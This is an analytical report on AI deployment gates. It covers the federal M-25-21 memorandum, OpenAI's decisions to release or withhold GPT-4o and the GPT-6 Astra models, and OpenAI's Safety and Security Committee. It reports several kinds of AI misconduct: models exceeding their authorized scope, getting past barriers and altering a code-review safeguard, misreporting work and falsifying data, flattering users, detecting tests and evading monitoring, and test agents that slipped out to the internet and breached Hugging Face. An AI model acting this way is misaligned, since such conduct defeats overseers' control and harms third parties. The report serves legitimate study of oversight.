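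But the memorandum has no accuracy thresholds like those in the British government's reference model. An agency must have a plan to stop using AI that does not perform at "an appropriate level", and the agency decides what that level is. A VA hospital could use a sepsis model that misses two out of three cases and still comply, provided it had tested the model, completed the other steps and had someone sign off. An agency that cannot examine a vendor's model may also send the vendor test data and accept the results, which lets the vendor see the test in advance.

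### Waivers and pilots

Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document these practices. They then had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not comply. Biometric Update reported that agencies could request extensions under the Biden-era memorandum. M-25-21 does not provide for extensions, but it allows waivers and exempts pilots.

Only the chief AI officer can grant a waiver, in coordination with other officials, and may not delegate the power. The officer must conclude in writing, from a risk assessment of the specific system, that a practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, with no limit on the number of recertifications. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) told agencies to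 publish a summary of each waiver and its justification by April 3, 2026. If an agency withholds a system from its public inventory, it must still publish how many such systems have waivers and how many practices it has waived for each.

These conditions are demanding, but the chief AI officer is an awkward choice to apply them, because the same officer must also promote AI use across the agency and OMB receives the waiver without having to approve it.

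Pilots are exempt from all seven practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency should let people opt out when possible and apply the practices where practicable. Some exemption is reasonable because an agency cannot learn how a tool works with real users until some of them try it. But M-25-21 sets no maximum number of people and no specific time limit, such as NHS England's four-month limit for AI scribes.

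Agencies can also skip most of the reporting for pilots. OMB requires details of safeguards only for fully deployed high-impact uses, so a pilot's public entry can omit them. Brookings found that nearly 60% of the federal AI uses with a known stage were pilots or not yet deployed.

### What agencies did

Some agencies put high-impact tools into use well before they finished the safeguards. In January 2026, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a part of DHS, launched an AI résumé screener while its "pre-deployment" testing was still under way. ICE had been using Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app, since May 2025 without a finished impact assessment, a fail-safe or an appeal process. MeriTalk quoted DHS's disclosure that ICE "did not train, test, or evaluate" the models behind the app. Agencies seem to have treated the year before the deadline as a grace period for new systems as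 well as old ones.

OMB's combined inventory, last updated on April 14, listed 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them high-impact, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). VA had 215 of the high-impact uses. Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. An agency may have followed a practice and left the field blank, but M-25-21 requires agencies to document what they did.

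FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* asked 28 agencies how they had responded to the deadline. DHS published its own update in July, more than three months late, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared it with the January version. Agencies dealt with their high-impact uses in several ways:

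| Response | Examples |
|---|---|
| Filled in the safeguard fields | VA, for its 90 deployed uses |
| Retired the use or moved it back to pre-deployment | Four uses at VA; one pilot at the State Department; ICE's résumé screener and its "Hurricane Score", which rated how likely immigrants were to evade the authorities; a Coast Guard tool for finding people in the water |
| Moved it back to a pilot | ICE's license-plate tool |
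| Decided it was not high-impact after all | Two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory; a records system at the Environmental Protection Agency; two DHS identity and visa tools |
| Had not completed the safeguards | The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed use; NASA's only use, which still lacked an independent review |

The second row contains only eight uses, compared with 445. The Labor Department and NASA also reported pausing or removing AI that did not comply, but did not say how many. Some of the eight may have ended for reasons unrelated to the rule. Wirtschafter guessed that ICE had dropped the Hurricane Score, which it had used since 2019, because it did not help.

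Waivers were even rarer. FedScoop described only one, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that had not been independently reviewed. The Energy Department did not class the tool as high-impact, so it did not need the waiver. National Law Review reported that the National Archives had planned to allow waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", and the VA's Office of Inspector General had not planned to grant any (VA OIG, 2025).

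A low number of waivers is weak evidence that agencies follow the practices, because there are easier ways to avoid them. A waiver requires a written risk assessment, a report to OMB and a public justification, while calling a system a pilot requires a certificate that the agency need not publish. An agency that decides a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact is supposed to publish a justification, but DHS omitted it for a traveler identity app and deleted the safeguard information it had already published. Boards should count reclassified systems and extended pilots as well as waivers.

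### A license-plate tool at ICE

ICE's "License Plate Capture and Analysis" tool went into operation in September 2025. M-25-21 presumes that tracking private vehicles over time is a high-impact use, and DHS classed the tool as high-impact. In the January 2026 inventory, every safeguard field for the tool read "in-progress".

ICE then had until April 3 to finish the work, obtain a waiver or stop using the tool. DHS published nothing about its choice at the time. When the new inventory appeared in July, ICE had changed the tool's status from deployed to pilot and deleted all the safeguard fields, giving no reason for either change.

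The public entry is no evidence that the gate worked, because it would look much the same whether or not the change was genuine. ICE could have restricted the tool to a few places for a few months, with its chief AI officer certifying this, or it could have changed one word in a spreadsheet and carried on as before. The pilot conditions also protect people less here than in an office trial, since drivers can hardly opt out of having their license plates photographed.

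An organization can close this loophole by allowing pilot status only before a system goes live, with a fixed end date and a cap on the number of people affected. A system that has already been in full use should have to pass the gate or stop.

### What inspectors found

Some systems never went through the go-live gate because nobody classed them as high-impact. VA put its AI scribe in that category but left out VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, two general-purpose chatbots that staff may use with patient information. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that staff were using the chatbots for work similar to the scribe's. Of 135 prompts that staff shared in an internal app, 79 were clinical, and 56 of those were for writing clinical notes. VA's AI leaders compared the chatbots to search engines, but the inspectors rejected the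 comparison because a chatbot produces new text, which can end up in a patient's record.

The inspectors also searched VA's system for reporting patient safety problems, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence that the chatbots were safe, because the system had no category for AI errors and VA could not identify which notes AI had helped to write.

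The memorandum tells agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy and let officials at the lowest appropriate level accept risk, which VA's leaders could cite in their defense. But it also requires agencies to manage risk in proportion to the danger, and the inspectors thought VA had neglected this requirement. VA broadly accepted their recommendations and promised rules for clinical use of the chatbots by April 2027, a year after the deadline for high-impact AI.

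Inspectors at the Department of Agriculture chose eight AI uses whose descriptions suggested they were high-impact. USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) reports that the department had not performed or documented the reviews required to classify them. The department also missed the April 3 deadline for the safeguards. Of its 82 AI uses in operation, 73 had started without the authorization to operate that its own rules require for every IT system. The inspectors blamed a process that put adoption ahead of controls. The department promised to require impact assessments by the end of September 2026 and finish the other fixes by the end of the year. The inspectors made four recommendations but did not recommend switching anything off in the meantime.

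These figures cover only the AI that staff reported. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the tax authority's inventory omitted several AI tools contracted to help build criminal cases. A board that relies on a list of approved systems should have somebody compare that list with purchasing records and network traffic to find undeclared tools.

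### Who can make an agency stop

OMB can ask an agency for its records and review its compliance, but M-25-21 sets no penalty for missing the deadline. Inspectors general and the GAO can investigate, publish their findings and recommend changes. The memorandum makes the agency that wants to use a system responsible for switching it off. California's regulator had stronger power over Cruise because it did not run the cars itself.

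A person harmed by a system almost certainly cannot sue an agency just for breaking M-25-21, because a footnote states that the memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for the public". Someone who loses a benefit or a federal job may still be able to challenge that decision under other laws, such as the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside arbitrary agency actions. The memorandum's own remedy is human review and appeal, which agencies must offer where appropriate. But none of the seven practices requires an agency to tell people that AI influenced a decision, so some will not know they have anything to appeal.

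## OpenAI's release decisions, from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2

A company that develops AI, like a federal agency under M-25-21, usually has to decide for itself whether to hold back or withdraw a system. OpenAI faced that choice four times between April 2025 and November 2026. It released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days, released GPT-6 Astra after pausing some of the model's training, withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's written thresholds for dangerous capabilities changed how it developed GPT-6, but no published threshold settled any of the four decisions.

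### GPT-4o and the uneasy testers

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began restoring the old version on April 28.

In a post on May 2, OpenAI explained how this had happened. The update had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, so the testers had only their impressions to weigh against the favorable numbers. The company released the update based on those numbers and later called this the wrong decision.

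The user trial was poor evidence. People tend to like flattery, so a flattering model would probably do at least as well in it as an honest one. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, so the trial partly tested the model on a measure it had been trained on. Of the evidence OpenAI had, probably only the testers' unease would have been different if the model had been better behaved.

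OpenAI then changed its launch rules, promising to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even if it could not measure them well and the user trials looked good. It also promised tests for sycophancy and an extra trial phase with volunteers. The new rule gives testers' impressions more weight than they had in April 2025, but someone must still decide how much concern justifies blocking a launch.

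### The Preparedness Framework

GPT-4o's flattery fell outside the company's most formal gate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which came out nine days before the update, covers only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). Each has two levels. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, while one at the Critical level could create a new kind of danger without precedent. For cybersecurity, the levels are:

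| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice | Have safeguards in place before release and before large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Have safeguards in place during development too; halt development until it has specified what they must be |

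Staff send one report on the test results and another on the planned safeguards to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release.

The group cannot refuse a release. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may reject the group's recommendation. Under the framework, executives can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". Executives appoint the members for one-year terms and choose the chair, so they can replace anyone who objects too often. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision, and the board can reverse it.

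The group has more influence than this suggests, because employees may ask for a summary of its recommendation and the test results, with some limits for sensitive information. An executive who overruled the group would therefore find it hard to hide that from the staff.

The framework also contains something close to a waiver, though unlike a proper waiver it has no end date. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must say so publicly, remain more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk.

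### The pauses in the summer of 2026

OpenAI paused different parts of its work at different times that summer. The first pause came after models under test broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Astra was not one of those models, but OpenAI stopped certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it improved its security, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

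On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical capability threshold. It had come to this conclusion the night before. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network access, and monitoring of everything the model did as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing down one of its models because of the model's hacking abilities.

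On August 18, OpenAI said it was pausing some model work over safety concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It had held back some of the larger training runs for future versions of Astra, and it restarted the main one on August 28. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on September 1.

All these pauses were partial, but they still slowed OpenAI while it was competing closely with Anthropic. Outsiders can't tell by how much, because the company had not published a release date for Astra. In November, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI had briefly paused training of its most capable systems and had only recently resumed, after cutting off the models' internet access. Bloomberg gave no dates for the pause, so it may have been a separate one in the fall.

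### Did OpenAI specify the safeguards in advance?

The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards for that level. As of April 2025, OpenAI had not specified them. The framework's list of security controls and its examples of other safeguards are for High models. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

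There is no sign that OpenAI updated the framework. Its announcements of August 7, September 1 and September 3, 2026 refer to the framework without mentioning a new version and use the 2025 definition of Critical. This supports the criticism that OpenAI reached its highest danger level without having decided what that level required.

OpenAI has a reasonable defense. It listed stricter controls within a day of concluding that Astra might be Critical, paused the work that did not meet them, and restarted its largest run only once new requirements were in place. The framework sets no deadline for specifying the safeguards. A list written in 2025 might also have missed the lessons of the Hugging Face incident.

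But the framework calls for a halt to "further development". It makes no exception for work that meets some interim controls, and OpenAI let such work continue. By August the company had a valuable model nearly ready and knew which controls it could put in place quickly, so a standard written then was likely to be one the model could meet.

The published standard also lists safeguards but not how well they have to work. For example, testers used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, to ask for help with cyberattacks. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The framework requires a pass mark for each safeguard, but the announcement does not give one, so readers cannot tell whether 85% would have stopped the release. The pass marks may be in an internal report that OpenAI withholds partly because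 it could help attackers. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to keep the details of the defenses secret, but a weaker reason to withhold the pass marks.

The criticism is therefore right about the timing and the missing pass marks, but OpenAI did add several layers of safeguards to Astra before release.

### The case for releasing GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released the model on September 3, two days after confirming that it was Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and that the company's leaders then found the safeguards sufficient. It does not say whether anyone dissented.

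The evidence of Astra's hacking ability was strong. With experts supervising but not helping, it found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and turned them into a working attack in 29 hours. The test version lacked some of the browser's usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI could have used that result to argue for the lower level, but it chose the higher one. It also initially limited the most advanced hacking capabilities to a small group of testers.

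The framework requires safeguards against a model that causes harm on its own as well as against malicious users. The relevant failures here are exceeding the authorized scope of a task and misreporting the work, both of which played a part in the later decision on GPT-6.1.

In OpenAI's own tests, Astra was much better than its predecessor at staying within its permitted scope. In one test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking exercises and placed an easier target nearby that they had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. Sol's figure is 56% in OpenAI's September 1 post and 48% on the launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra's figure is zero in all three documents, but a director who noticed the different figures for Sol should ask whether the tests were the same.

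A second test put a barrier in the models' way, such as a message denying them access. Astra looked for a way around it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found a weakness that the first test had missed. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra went beyond the exercise, for instance by attacking open-source software projects. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in only 2 of 500 runs, but users often leave out such clear instructions.

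OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to its coding tool, to see what Astra would have done. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of them, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra's rate of 0.063% is low, but it equals about 630 cases per million tasks. In one case, Astra changed a safeguard that blocked unreviewed code from going live.

Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra. It was also ten times as likely to fail to mention that a search tool was broken. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. Sol had done so in 36 of 100.

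However, Astra's chain of thought revealed less about misbehavior than Sol's. Developers monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because it had done better in the alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. But monitoring matters most if those tests are wrong, so good test results are a poor reason to accept weaker monitoring.

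Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that finding no failures in these tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Decision-makers need such caveats before they approve a release.

### When a model recognizes a test

The alignment tests could be wrong because models increasingly detect that they are being tested. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will pass, as will one that always behaves well, so the test cannot distinguish between them. Similarly, TSB's test in one data center could not show whether two centers would work together.

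Some simple arithmetic shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model exceeds its authority in a share p of real tasks, never does so when it recognizes a test, and recognizes a share r of tests. Then

measured failure rate = (1 − r) × p.

If p is 2% and the model recognizes 95% of tests, the measured rate is 0.1%. A tester who ran 300 trials would see no failures about three times in four, and the rule of three would then give an upper limit of 1%, half the true rate. The model would fail to recognize only about 15 of the 300 trials as tests, so only those would measure its real behavior, and 15 trials without a failure support a limit of only 20% (3/15).

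Nobody knows r for Astra. In Apollo's tests, Astra wrote that it might be in a test in 41% of runs at one reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. These figures leave out any tests it recognized without writing so, and they may include runs in which the suspicion didn't change its behavior. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

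Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only when it correctly believed they were fake, the 12% figure overstates the danger. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the system card.

OpenAI made its tests more like real work by replaying its employees' tasks. Another model, asked to pick the real run from a pair, chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Even so, Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% of the original runs, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either Astra or Sol had voiced such a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, which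 suggests that the improvement is at least partly real. But this check cannot detect suspicions that a model does not voice.

*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of Astra's apparently better behavior may be a warning sign. The published results are not enough to determine whether this is true. Evidence from real use after release could help, so a developer that releases such a model should start with few users and decide beforehand what conditions would make it stop the release.

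### Withholding GPT-6.1, releasing GPT-6.2

On September 28, 2026, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorization, or for how it told users about its work.

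Jain described a trade-off with "laziness". A model that gives up at the first obstacle is of little use, but one that never gives up may push past an obstacle that somebody put there on purpose. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, which users would probably have liked. OpenAI withheld it anyway, because its rules after GPT-4o required it to put problems with a model's behavior ahead of qualities that users value.

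OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 is better evidence of a working gate than its approvals are, because a company that approves everything would have released that model too. But OpenAI gave up fairly little by refusing. It kept selling GPT-6 Astra, and customers could still buy the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol, whose prices appear in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Withholding GPT-6 would have been a harder test of the gate.

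GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed its system card on his blog, thezvi, and the passages he quotes compare it with GPT-6 Astra in words, without figures. On the two failings that stopped GPT-6.1, the published results are:

| | GPT-6 Astra (released) | GPT-6.1 Astra (withheld) | GPT-6.2 Astra (released) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeding authorized scope | 0% with the planted target; 19% after a barrier; 12% in AISI's simulation, or 0.4% with clearer instructions | Below the bar; figures undisclosed | Similar to GPT-6 on most alignment tests |
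| Misreporting its work | A quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on coding tasks; a tenth of it with a broken search tool | Below the bar; figures undisclosed | More likely than GPT-6 to leave out known obstacles |
| Signs of recognizing tests | 9.6% of replayed tasks; 41% to 51% of Apollo's runs | Undisclosed | More than GPT-6 |

OpenAI therefore released a model that was worse than GPT-6 in one of the two areas that had led it to withhold GPT-6.1. It may have held both models to the same standard. GPT-6.2 could have been much better than GPT-6.1 and only slightly worse than GPT-6, and so met a standard that GPT-6.1 had missed. Or OpenAI may have lowered the standard. It had reasons to want a new model on sale, because it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic was days away from its stock market debut. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without GPT-6.1's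 figures.

Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve. He is right that the same score is weaker evidence from a model that recognizes more tests. That makes GPT-6.2's safety less certain but does not show that the model behaves worse.

In September, OpenAI promised not to let monitoring get worse "beyond a limit" unless it found new ways to demonstrate that its models were aligned. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring in some tests. OpenAI did not specify the limit in September, so outsiders cannot use the promise to check whether the new model exceeded it.

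GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released at the High level for AI self-improvement. The 2025 framework requires High security controls for such a model, and OpenAI increased its monitoring. As with GPT-6, the threshold the model reached determined which protections it needed, and OpenAI's executives then judged whether those protections were good enough.

### Should a threshold have decided?

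Fixed pass marks for every release would have drawbacks. GPT-4o did well in the tests OpenAI had at the time, so a gate based only on those tests would have let it through. A developer cannot set a pass mark for a failure it has not thought of, and a model that recognizes tests may meet any pass mark. And as far as the public record shows, OpenAI relied on judgment when it stopped GPT-6.1.

But the same executives could have used their judgment to let GPT-6.1 through. A fixed condition is most useful when the people making the decision strongly want to approve the release. OpenAI could use both fixed conditions and judgment if judgment could only add reasons to refuse. A model would have to meet every pass mark, and a tester's well-founded unease could still stop it. An executive who wanted to release a model that had missed a pass mark would need a recorded waiver.

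OpenAI's board could check whether the release standard changed between September and November by asking for the results of GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same tests, along with the pass marks and the dates they were set. If there were no pass marks, the board would learn that there had been no defined standard.

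## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee: a board committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's chief executive approves its releases, but the Safety and Security Committee can halt them. The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. An agreement with California's attorney general has backed the committee's power to halt releases since October 2025. The directors can use that power only if they learn of a problem in time, and at least one former director has described learning of important decisions after they were made.

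### What the earlier board did not hear

Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, said on a podcast in 2024 that the directors were not told about ChatGPT's launch in advance and learned of it on Twitter. She has also described a GPT-4 test that Microsoft ran in Bing in India. The test bypassed the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that was supposed to review new models first. By her account, the directors heard about it from an employee instead of management.

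Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he disagreed with Toner's recollection. Bret Taylor, who became chair after she left, pointed to an outside review of the board's decision to dismiss Altman in November 2023. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety. That finding explains the dismissal but does not contradict Toner's claim about what the directors knew. OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a research preview, so managers may honestly have thought it too minor to bring to the board.

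Microsoft first told The New York Times that the Indian test had not used any OpenAI model, then acknowledged that it had used an early version of GPT-4. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Campbell testified about a model and the Deployment Safety Board. She did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she wanted the company "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful" (*Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*).

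When the board dismissed Altman, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left. Directors are more likely to halt one release over missing information than to dismiss a chief executive, because halting a release is much less disruptive.

### The October 2025 memorandum

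In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. California's attorney general, who supervises charities with assets in the state, agreed not to oppose the change in return for the commitments in the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware obtained similar commitments, according to its Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

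Under paragraph 8, the commercial board may consider only the mission when it decides safety and security matters, not shareholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. This rule is much stricter than the ordinary duty of oversight that Boeing's shareholders relied on, but a breach is hard to prove because it depends on what a director was thinking. A director could also argue that revenue serves the mission, because the Foundation owns roughly a quarter of the company and uses its wealth for charity.

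Paragraph 9 keeps the committee within the Foundation. It also calls for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

Under paragraph 10, the committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the commercial one. He may attend every meeting of the commercial board and its committees, and he receives whatever that board regularly receives, plus any additional safety information it gets. But if managers tell the commercial board nothing about a problem, paragraph 10 does not require them to tell the chair. A stronger clause would let the whole committee question staff and read test results directly.

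Paragraph 11 is the strongest. It lets the committee require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit release. The committee could therefore halt a model like the flattering version of GPT-4o, which crossed no threshold. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair and a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press that the committee dealt with much more than existential concerns. Fortune (2025) gave a chatbot that harms people's mental health as an example of what the committee could stop. The Foundation must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority.

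Paragraph 24 sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. This gives the committee an outside enforcer, which the White House memorandum on high-impact AI does not provide for federal agencies. Neither the attorney general nor OpenAI can end the agreement alone. But they are its only parties, so an employee who believed that executives had ignored the committee would have to persuade the attorney general to act.

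Three documents that would settle how the committee works are still unpublished: the September 2024 board resolution that sets out its authority, the contract for the approval right, and an agreement on the staff and services the company must provide to the Foundation. OpenAI also has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security matter, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned over the restructuring.

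Without these documents, outsiders cannot tell whether a release needs the committee's consent or goes ahead unless the committee objects, in which case the directors in effect approve any release they never hear about. The term "approval right" suggests that consent is needed. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company's safety determinations "may be" reviewed by its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee.

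### Two requests for delay

Kolter testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested model delays twice. He said its questions or requests for data before a final review had also caused delays on many other occasions. He reported no resistance. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* reports that the jury ruled against Musk because he had sued too late, so the verdict did not depend on how well OpenAI manages safety.

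This sworn testimony is the best public evidence that the committee does more than ratify management's decisions. Because of this testimony, even Not For Private Gain, which is critical of OpenAI's oversight, rates the company as compliant on the power to halt releases.

But the testimony doesn't include which models the committee delayed, how long the delays lasted, or what the committee wanted done before release. It also doesn't include the total number of reviews, and two delays in five reviews would be a very different record from two in fifty. Kolter described both delays as requests. If executives agreed to both, the committee's power to stop a release against their wishes is untested. There is also no public account of the committee's part in the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra.

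### Who knew what before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI staff had seen warning signs for weeks before the company's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports the June 27 decision, and Not For Private Gain gives the date testing resumed.

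| 2026 | Event | Who is known to have been aware |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an AI agent use an unauthorized message board, and sees agents reach the internet without permission | That team |
| June 27 | A security alert leads to agents in a test; staff decide not to stop it | On-call staff |
| July 4–5 | The agents' activity crashes an internal service, and OpenAI opens a security incident | The security team and the leaders handling the incident |
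| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume after repairs | OpenAI's summary does not name who approved this |
| July 11–12 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public, but not who was behind it |
| July 19–20 | An alert prompts an investigation, which connects OpenAI's models to the attack | OpenAI's security team |
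| July 21 | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and discloses its role | The Safety and Security Committee, at the latest |

The first warning did not reach the right managers. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know the message board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. They treated the outage as a security fault, closed the known route and let testing resume. Within about a day, the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

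Restarting the tests was a go-live decision, although nothing was about to reach the public. The repairs showed that one way out was closed, but not whether the models would search for another. The models did search for another. The people making the decision did not have the team's observations from May, which were the evidence that could have changed it.

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that the committee was overseeing its review of the incident and receiving regular briefings on the new controls. It did not say whether the committee already knew about the events of May and June. This remains unknown, though OpenAI could easily clarify it. Either the information failed to reach the directors, or they knew and let the tests continue.

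The power to halt a release would not have helped here, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The 2024 resolution, as quoted in the memorandum, gives the committee oversight of "model development and deployment", which probably includes testing. Whether its approval right lets it stop a test depends on the unpublished contract. Other developers should put the power to stop tests in writing, since a model can do serious damage before anyone proposes to release it.

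Not For Private Gain argues that these events raise doubts about whether OpenAI considered only its mission, as paragraph 8 requires. On the public facts, this argument is weak because the paragraph binds directors, while on-call staff made the June 27 decision. There is no public sign that a director had any part in restarting the tests. The coalition's question about how OpenAI keeps the committee informed of incidents is stronger.

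A short list of events could go to the chair automatically, as serious incidents at Boeing were later supposed to reach directors within about 24 hours. If the list had included any model that reached the internet without permission, the chair would have heard in late May, more than six weeks before the breach. OpenAI could reasonably reply that part-time directors should not hear about every security alert, and that the May observations looked less important at the time. But the list would be short, and reporting would not depend on how important an event looked.

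OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this rule had existed on June 27 and the alert had been in that category, the staff on call would have had to stop the test. OpenAI's summary of these changes does not mention when the committee must be told.

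Public officials have also been questioning OpenAI. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September, called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and objected to redactions in its report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Representative Greg Casar told the company its reply to his questions was insufficient because it had not released the logs he wanted. California's attorney general is also investigating, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website. That investigation matters most for the committee because the attorney general can take OpenAI to court over the memorandum.

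### Staff of its own

The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in early 2026 and still had no chief executive in September. At the Musk trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His description is worrying because he chairs the nonprofit that is supposed to supervise the company's safety researchers, though it may be accurate about where they work.

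Under paragraph 13, the company must lend the Foundation the people and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about how much that is, the Foundation's board decides, so a shortage of staff would be the Foundation's own responsibility. But borrowed staff would not be independent, because they would be reviewing their own employer. The Foundation can afford to hire outsiders. In March it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, and ten reviewers at $1 million a year each would cost 1% of that.

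For now, the committee probably relies on evidence from the company's own teams, so changes to those teams affect it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

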